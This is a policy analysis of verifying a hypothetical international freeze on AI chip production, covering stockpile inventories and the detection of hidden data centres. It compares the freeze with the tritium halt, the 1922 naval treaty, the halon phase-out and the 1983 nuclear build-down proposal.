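Leaving chips idle is expensive. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented out all year would earn about $24,000, nearly as much as it cost new. Keeping 100,000 of them idle would mean giving up roughly $2.3 billion a year after electricity (own arithmetic). A company would rarely do that for long, especially if a freeze pushed rents higher. A government preparing for a possible breakout might accept the cost, so the risk of large idle stockpiles comes mainly from states. A company that hid chips would be more likely to run them, which would make them easier to find.

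### What stored chips need before use

Stockpiled AI chips can't train a model without power, cooling, and the servers, network switches and cables that let them work together. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), most of which turns into heat that a cooling system must remove. Patel and colleagues think Huawei is stockpiling switches as well as chips, which would make sense if it expected to lose access to foreign suppliers.

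Software would be a smaller obstacle in a freeze than it is now. Declared chips of the same design would still be in use everywhere, so programmers would keep writing for them. Firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, could be a bigger obstacle. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with security updates, so that the owner of a hidden chip would have to accept tracking or go without the updates. They don't expect this to stop a capable state.

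Attrition would free up buildings and power, which may be the hardest things to hide, for stockpiled chips. If 14% of a stock of 50 million H100e failed over five years, declared data centres would have spare room and electricity for about 7 million H100e (own arithmetic). Buildings planned for chips that owners could no longer buy would add more capacity. A state could move hidden chips into the empty racks within weeks of leaving the agreement, and one willing to risk detection might install some earlier. Inspectors should therefore keep counting chips at declared sites after the first inventory. Parties that feared a quick breakout could also agree to disconnect unused power lines and cooling plants.

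### Taking the opening inventory

Almost everything about hidden stock depends on how accurately the parties count chips when the freeze begins. The basic check is simple:

chips made = chips declared + chips certified as destroyed + chips missing

Public data don't show who owns many of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million worldwide at the end of 2025. They call these chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The other 4.5 million included 1.1 million attributed to China and 3.4 million held by a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be about 5% of the world total, the same share as in the hidden warehouse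 example.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to survey the largest data centres, and located only about 15% of the total. It did not look for smaller sites, so a government search should find considerably more.

Public estimates of production are also too rough for a hidden store of this size to show up in them. Epoch AI derives most of them from company revenues and estimated prices. For Amazon, You et al. estimated 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, based partly on the size of two large data centres. That is a range of about 670,000 H100e (own arithmetic). Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output were proportionally even further apart. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips and You et al. about 800,000, though the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

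Inspectors would therefore need the manufacturers' sales records to compare with what they found on site. Scher and colleagues propose that each party submit a register of its larger clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. The party would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects will have bought most of their hardware through sellers who kept records.

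A seller with its own records and access to a buyer's buildings can measure a gap between the chips delivered and the chips on site. For example, according to Epoch AI's smuggling report, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The comparison does not show where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI treats the case as an unproven allegation.

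Inspectors could not rely on records alone, because people falsify them. In written testimony to a US House committee, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information which found that smugglers expecting an inspection had faked the identity of servers they had already sent to China. Inspectors would have to arrive with little warning and examine the chips themselves. They would also have a weaker check on Huawei than on Nvidia, because the Chinese government could control both the maker's records and the buyers'.

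Scher and colleagues would inventory chips in stages. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100e, by day 10 for those above 1,000, by day 100 for those above 100, and within two years for the rest, down to 16. They acknowledge that staged deadlines could give states more chances to hide chips, so they propose that governments start collecting information about one another's data centres before the agreement takes effect. They also suggest that governments buy chips from small owners, including broken chips at a lower price. This could bring in forgotten or awkward holdings cheaply but would not tempt a state that wanted to keep a secret reserve.

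### Finding hidden data centres

Hidden chips use electricity and give off heat when they run. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what an outsider could see at different sizes. The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes that the chips run at half their rated speed.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
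| 100,000 H100e | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 4 months |
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 3 years |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 32 years |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | More than 300 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. Detection could therefore begin to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW (own inference). Intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher with public images.

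The limit is based on power, so newer chips allow more computing below it. B200s need about a third less power than H100s for the same speed, so a 10 MW site could hold around 15,000 H100e of them (own arithmetic). A freeze would at least stop this figure from rising with each new generation of chips.

The builders of the sites in Clymer's sample were not trying to hide them. To hide a data centre, a state could put it underground, disguise it as another kind of plant or generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

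Electricity records can narrow the search where utilities cooperate. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, chemical works and cryptocurrency mines. American officials had identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter to check that none houses a data centre. This is practical because there are probably only a few thousand sites of this size worldwide. If the search included sites as small as 1 MW, inspectors would have too many hospitals, hotels and cold stores to visit.

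None of this helps find chips in storage, which use no power and could sit in any warehouse. Inspectors would depend on sales records and on people who know about the chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up human intelligence, including whistleblowers and interviews, within a year. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking other countries for clusters of every size down to 16 H100e, but give satellites no role below 1,000 H100e.

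Rewards for reporting hidden chips could be large and still cost little compared with the chips' value. American securities law pays informants who expose serious fraud 10–30% of the penalties collected. A store of 100,000 H100s would be worth about $2.5 billion at the price of new chips, so a reward of 1% would be $25 million. Informants would also need a safe way out of the country, because the state that hid the chips would try to catch them.

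A warehouse needs far fewer staff than a data centre, so fewer people could report it. But inspectors would have longer to find the hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can enter the hidden stock, the search only has to cover chips that existed when the agreement began. Guards and technicians who change jobs or fall out with their employers might report it. One discovery can also expose earlier cases, as Epoch AI notes of smuggling, where catching a repeat offender often reveals past shipments. Even so, Epoch AI's estimates of the share of chip smuggling that comes to light range from 10% to 80%, with a median of about 25%, and those are guesses based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Governments could not count on a higher detection rate against a state that hid its chips and told only a few people.

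## What happened when production of other stocks was stopped

No one has frozen AI chip production, but governments have stopped making other things and relied on the remaining stock. The closest mathematical parallel is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that most modern nuclear warheads need.

### Tritium in nuclear warheads

A few grams of tritium make a warhead far more powerful. As the core begins to explode, the tritium fuses with deuterium, another form of hydrogen, and releases neutrons that speed up the chain reaction. According to a late 2020 commentary from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Britain's Trident warhead would yield only 0.3 kilotons without tritium, instead of about 100. Tritium decays into helium with a half-life of 12.3 years, a loss of about 5.5% a year, so the armed forces must replace the small steel bottle of gas in each warhead every few years.

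In 1984 the British journalist Tom Wilkie argued in *New Scientist* that a halt to tritium production would cripple nuclear arsenals, according to Peace Magazine. In 1988 J. Carson Mark, a former head of theoretical physics at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three other Americans, Thomas Davies, Milton Hoenig and Paul Leventhal, turned the idea into a negotiating plan in *Science*. They wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making tritium and cut their arsenals as it decayed. Each side could keep its most valued warheads at full strength by taking tritium from other warheads, but it would have to retire more warheads every year.

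Mark argued that decay would set a "built-in deadline" for arms talks, according to the Washington Post report *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials* (Smith, 1989). Leventhal's Nuclear Control Institute estimated that the two countries would have to retire up to half of their 25,000 warheads. That count must leave out many smaller weapons, since the United States alone had about 23,000 warheads of all kinds.

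Some supporters of arms control opposed the plan. The Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, feared it would affect American and Soviet weapons unequally. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory pointed out that a state could design warheads that used little or no tritium, or secretly make small amounts in power stations or ships' reactors. Linton Brooks of the National Security Council staff called it "a technical solution to a political problem" and doubted that the cuts it forced would make the country safer.

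The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a halt, but American tritium production stopped in 1988, when the Department of Energy shut its reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina for safety reasons. The Soviet Union had made no matching commitment, and an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1989) warned that the American reserve would run out by that summer, which would amount to unilateral disarmament.

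The tritium reserve lasted because the United States was retiring warheads about as fast as their tritium decayed. *Awash in Tritium* (Cochran, Paine and Norris, 1991), a draft report for the NRDC, gives the size of the arsenal and the plans for it. The middle column below is this report's own calculation, which assumes that each warhead always needs the same amount of tritium and that the stock exactly met the needs of the 1988 arsenal.

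| Date | Warheads that the remaining tritium could supply | Warheads in the arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1988 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| June 1991 | 18,900 | 19,000 |
| 2000 | 11,700 | 12,000 (planned) |
| 2010 | 6,600 | 12,000 (planned), or 4,000 with a second arms treaty |

The tritium supply was less tight than the table suggests. Cochran and colleagues assume an 18-month reserve in 1986, and the government also reduced the amount of tritium tied up in transport and processing. They conclude that the existing tritium would last until 2000 without new production, or until about 2014 if a second treaty cut the arsenal to 4,000.

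The United States was cutting its arsenal because the Cold War was ending, not because its tritium was decaying, and it recovered the tritium from each warhead it retired. In the RAND study *Generating Tritium Using Civilian Reactors*, Solomon (1992) called the halt in tritium production an "unintentional moratorium" and thought that arms cuts were offsetting the decay.

The Department of Energy still wanted to restart production. It said it needed a five-year reserve, which Cochran and colleagues accused it of inventing to justify new reactors. They calculated that a two-year reserve would delay the restart from 1991 to 1997. The NRDC was campaigning against the reactors, but later events supported its case for delay. In *The Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program*, Rowberg (2001) told Congress that recycled tritium would last until 2005 at the warhead levels then in force, and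 until 2011 at the lower levels of the second treaty.

The United States managed for 15 years without new tritium. Production resumed in 2003, when operators put 240 lithium rods into a civilian power reactor in Tennessee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Civilian Reactor Produces Tritium*. Owners of AI chips could similarly stretch their stock by moving working boards out of damaged servers. They would also be under less pressure, since tritium decays at 5.5% a year, slightly above the likely range for permanent chip failures.

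However, a tritium halt would have been a stronger measure than a chip freeze in three ways. Tritium decays in storage, so SIPRI sees no point in hoarding it secretly, whereas a hidden chip hardly ages. All tritium also decays at the same known rate, so each side can calculate how much the other has left. And a warhead with too little tritium loses most of its power, as the Trident figures show, whereas an owner left with half as many chips can still train the same model in roughly twice the time.

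The objections to the tritium plan carry over better to AI chips. A weapons state could design warheads that need less tritium, just as an AI developer could use algorithms that need less computing power. Secret production in small amounts would also be a problem. Kalinowski and Colschen (1995), in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, tried to cover every route by which a state could divert more than one gram of tritium in a year.

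China might also raise an objection the Soviets once made. From 1957 to 1970, American negotiators sought an international halt to the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Smith reports that the Soviets refused because the United States had a much larger stockpile and spare production capacity.

### The battleship holiday

Navies retire battleships mainly because better ones appear, as chip owners do with old accelerators, and not because the ships decay on a schedule. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions, such as two new ships for Britain. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, gives the limits on total tonnage as 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each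 for France and Italy. After the ten years, a navy could replace a ship that was at least 20 years old with one of no more than 35,000 tons.

The five powers later extended the holiday on building capital ships through 1936 in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930. The fleets shrank because the treaties required navies to get rid of ships, and almost no battleships left service because of wear. The disposals started with more than 1.6 million tons of old and unfinished ships, according to the Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025). The three largest navies together had 48 capital ships after the first treaty had taken full effect, and 39 after the second.

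Scrapping ships also made the bargain acceptable to Japan. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that accepting a smaller fleet would oblige the Americans to cut theirs. A freeze under which American and Chinese chips wore out at the same rate would offer China nothing comparable, because the American lead would stay at about 7 to 1.

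When the Washington treaty paused battleship construction, navies rebuilt the ships they had. The treaty allowed this mainly to protect old ships against aircraft and submarines, and limited the added weight to 3,000 tons a ship. Navies also fitted new boilers and engines while the ships were in dock. Japan completed the *Kongō* in 1913 and rebuilt it, and by the late 1930s it could make 30 knots, faster than when it was new. All eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 had entered service between 1916 and 1923.

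The battleship case supports the argument that a freeze would keep old chips in service, since a navy had little reason to discard an old battleship while its rivals could not build better ones. Better software would improve old chips as new boilers improved old ships, and probably by much more.

Navies also spent money on ships that the holiday did not cover. Article XI of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) limited warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons each, but the treaty did not limit their number. Navies were soon building ships as large as the limit allowed. Japan alone laid down 12 heavy cruisers between 1922 and 1928. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, describes France's first two as virtually unprotected, which helped designers fit large guns and high speed into 10,000 tons. A conference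 in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, and the powers did not cap their total tonnage until 1930.

Under a chip freeze, manufacturers could turn to gaming cards and car chips, much as navies turned to cruisers when the Washington Naval Treaty restricted battleship construction. Even the treaty's 10,000-ton limit on cruisers was hard to enforce. Italy's *Zara* class exceeded it by more than 1,000 tons, and other governments had no right to board the ships and check. Chip designers could similarly understate their chips' performance in published ratings.

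The Washington Naval Treaty let the United States complete two half-built battlecruisers as the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which turned out to matter more in the Second World War than most battleships did. A chip treaty that let plants convert half-built accelerators into a permitted product would run a similar risk, since that product could prove more important than the accelerators.

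The Washington treaty expired on 31 December 1936 because Japan, which wanted naval equality with the United States and Britain, had given notice in December 1934 that it would leave. The next day Britain laid down two new battleships. The first took almost four years to enter service. British armour makers had lost so much capacity that the navy ordered some of the armour for its new aircraft carriers from Czechoslovakia.

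Under the 1930 London Naval Treaty, Japan disarmed the battlecruiser *Hiei* and kept it for training. It then rebuilt the ship and returned it to the fleet in early 1940, most of a year before Britain's first new battleship was ready. Chips that a government had switched off but kept would return to use far faster than *Hiei* did.

The comparison between battleships and AI chips is weakest on how long production takes and how easily rivals can see it. A new battleship took years to build in a dock that foreign attachés could watch, so a navy that broke the treaty would have given its rivals time to respond. New AI chips could appear about five months after a plant resumed making them, and the plant might be making legal phone chips in the meantime.

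### Halon in fire extinguishers

Halons are gases that put out fires without damaging electronics or harming people in the room, which made them popular in aircraft, ships, tanks and computer centres. They also destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, developed countries stopped producing halons for fire-fighting at the start of 1994, and developing countries had until 2010.

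The ban on halon production let users keep the halon they had, and they learned to bank it. Cortina, who directed an American industry body for halon recycling, defines a halon bank as the gas in installed equipment plus the gas that owners have recovered from old systems and stored. Owners who could switch to carbon dioxide or other extinguishing agents did so, and their halon went to airlines, armed forces and oil companies that could not. Users had once released much halon in tests and training exercises, but they largely stopped when they could no longer buy new gas.

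UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, estimated that the world still had about 50,000 tonnes of halon 1301, the type most used in aircraft, at the end of 2005, 12 years after production had stopped in developed countries. Its previous assessment, in 2002, had put the stock at 39,000 tonnes. By then only a few developing countries could still make the gas, so most of the 28% increase must reflect better counting. This makes it hard to tell from these estimates how fast the stock was actually shrinking.

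Later research has not removed the doubt. *Bayesian assessment of halocarbon banks*, by Lickley and colleagues, combined several kinds of evidence and concluded that the banks of halons and related gases were very likely larger than international assessments had suggested, and that factories had probably made more than governments reported. It warns that this uncertainty makes it harder to check whether countries are complying with the protocol.

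If the opening count of a chip stock were off by 28%, the error would hide as much capacity as eight years of attrition at 3% a year would remove (own arithmetic). Chips should be easier to count than halon, because they have serial numbers and only a few companies make them. But halon was covered by a treaty with regular reporting and a standing technical committee, and nobody was trying to use halon to gain an advantage over a rival.

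Supplies still lasted for decades. In 2022, 28 years after developed countries stopped making halon 1301, airliners still carried it in the fire-suppression systems of their cargo holds. Halon availability was also on the agenda that year for governments that belong to the Montreal Protocol, after the pandemic delayed a discussion planned for 2020, according to a UNEP meeting paper. Old hardware could similarly stay in use long after a chip freeze, with the most determined users buying it as others gave it up.

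Most halon users had alternatives, so demand fell along with supply. AI developers have no good substitute for accelerators, and a freeze would probably make them want more. An extinguisher also uses up its gas only when someone sets it off or it leaks, so a small stockpile can protect many aircraft for a long time, whereas chip owners make money by running their chips constantly.

The larger difference is that halon harms the ozone layer only when it escapes, so the Montreal Protocol could achieve most of its aim while leaving a large bank of the gas in cylinders. But a large bank of AI chips is itself the danger that a freeze is meant to reduce, because its owner could start a forbidden training run at any time.

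The protocol also still lets factories make halon 1301 as a raw material for other chemicals, including the insecticide fipronil. Governments have to trust that the gas goes where its makers say it does. Inspectors would face the same difficulty with processor dies that could go into a gaming card or an accelerator.

### The build-down proposal of 1983

In 1983 three American senators proposed to shrink nuclear arsenals without waiting for anything to decay or wear out. William Cohen, a Republican, suggested in January that each side should eliminate two older weapons for every new one it deployed. He and the Democrat Sam Nunn promoted this as a "guaranteed mutual build-down", in the words that the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the proposal preserves, and the Republican Charles Percy joined them. The appeal was that both sides could modernise and still end up with fewer weapons:

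weapons afterwards = weapons before − (number retired for each new one − 1) × new weapons

A secret American analysis, since published by the State Department, calculated the consequences. By the highest count, the United States had 2,273 missiles and bombers. If it added 830 new ones, it would have to retire 1,660 old ones, leaving 1,443. The Soviet Union had about 2,400, most of them already modern, so it could build nothing and keep them all. The American starting figure depended on whether the count included B-52 bombers stored in a desert "boneyard". With the lowest count of 1,929, the United States would end up with 1,099, less than half the Soviet total (own arithmetic).

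By September the senators had revised the plan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senators seek attrition in old nuclear warheads* (1983) reported that the new version would require each side to destroy up to three warheads for each new one, and would set a steadily falling limit on the arsenals' total destructive capacity. President Reagan wanted to keep modernising American forces, and in October he added a version of the build-down to his position in the strategic arms talks. Clark, his national security adviser, had warned him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the Soviets would be "skeptical, if not hostile". Clark expected them to bargain over the ratio and over the stored B-52s. The Soviets rejected the idea, and the talks broke off that December. The treaty the two countries signed in 1991 used fixed ceilings instead.

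A build-down of AI chips would need to count computing capacity, much as the senators came to limit destructive power as well as warheads. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so an owner who scrapped two H100s for each new B200 would still gain about 25% in capacity. The parties would also have to decide whether chips that had already failed could earn credit, as in the boneyard dispute. If 3% of a stock of 50 million H100e failed in a year, and owners could replace every two failed H100e with one new H100e, they could add 0.75 million H100e and the stock would shrink by 1.5% instead of 3% (own arithmetic).

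China would be in the position the United States held in 1983. If China built 1.1 million H100e in a year and retired 2.2 million, its stock would fall from 5 million to 3.9 million. The United States could build nothing and still keep its 36 million, apart from ordinary failures, so its lead would grow from about 7 to 1 to about 9 to 1 (own arithmetic).
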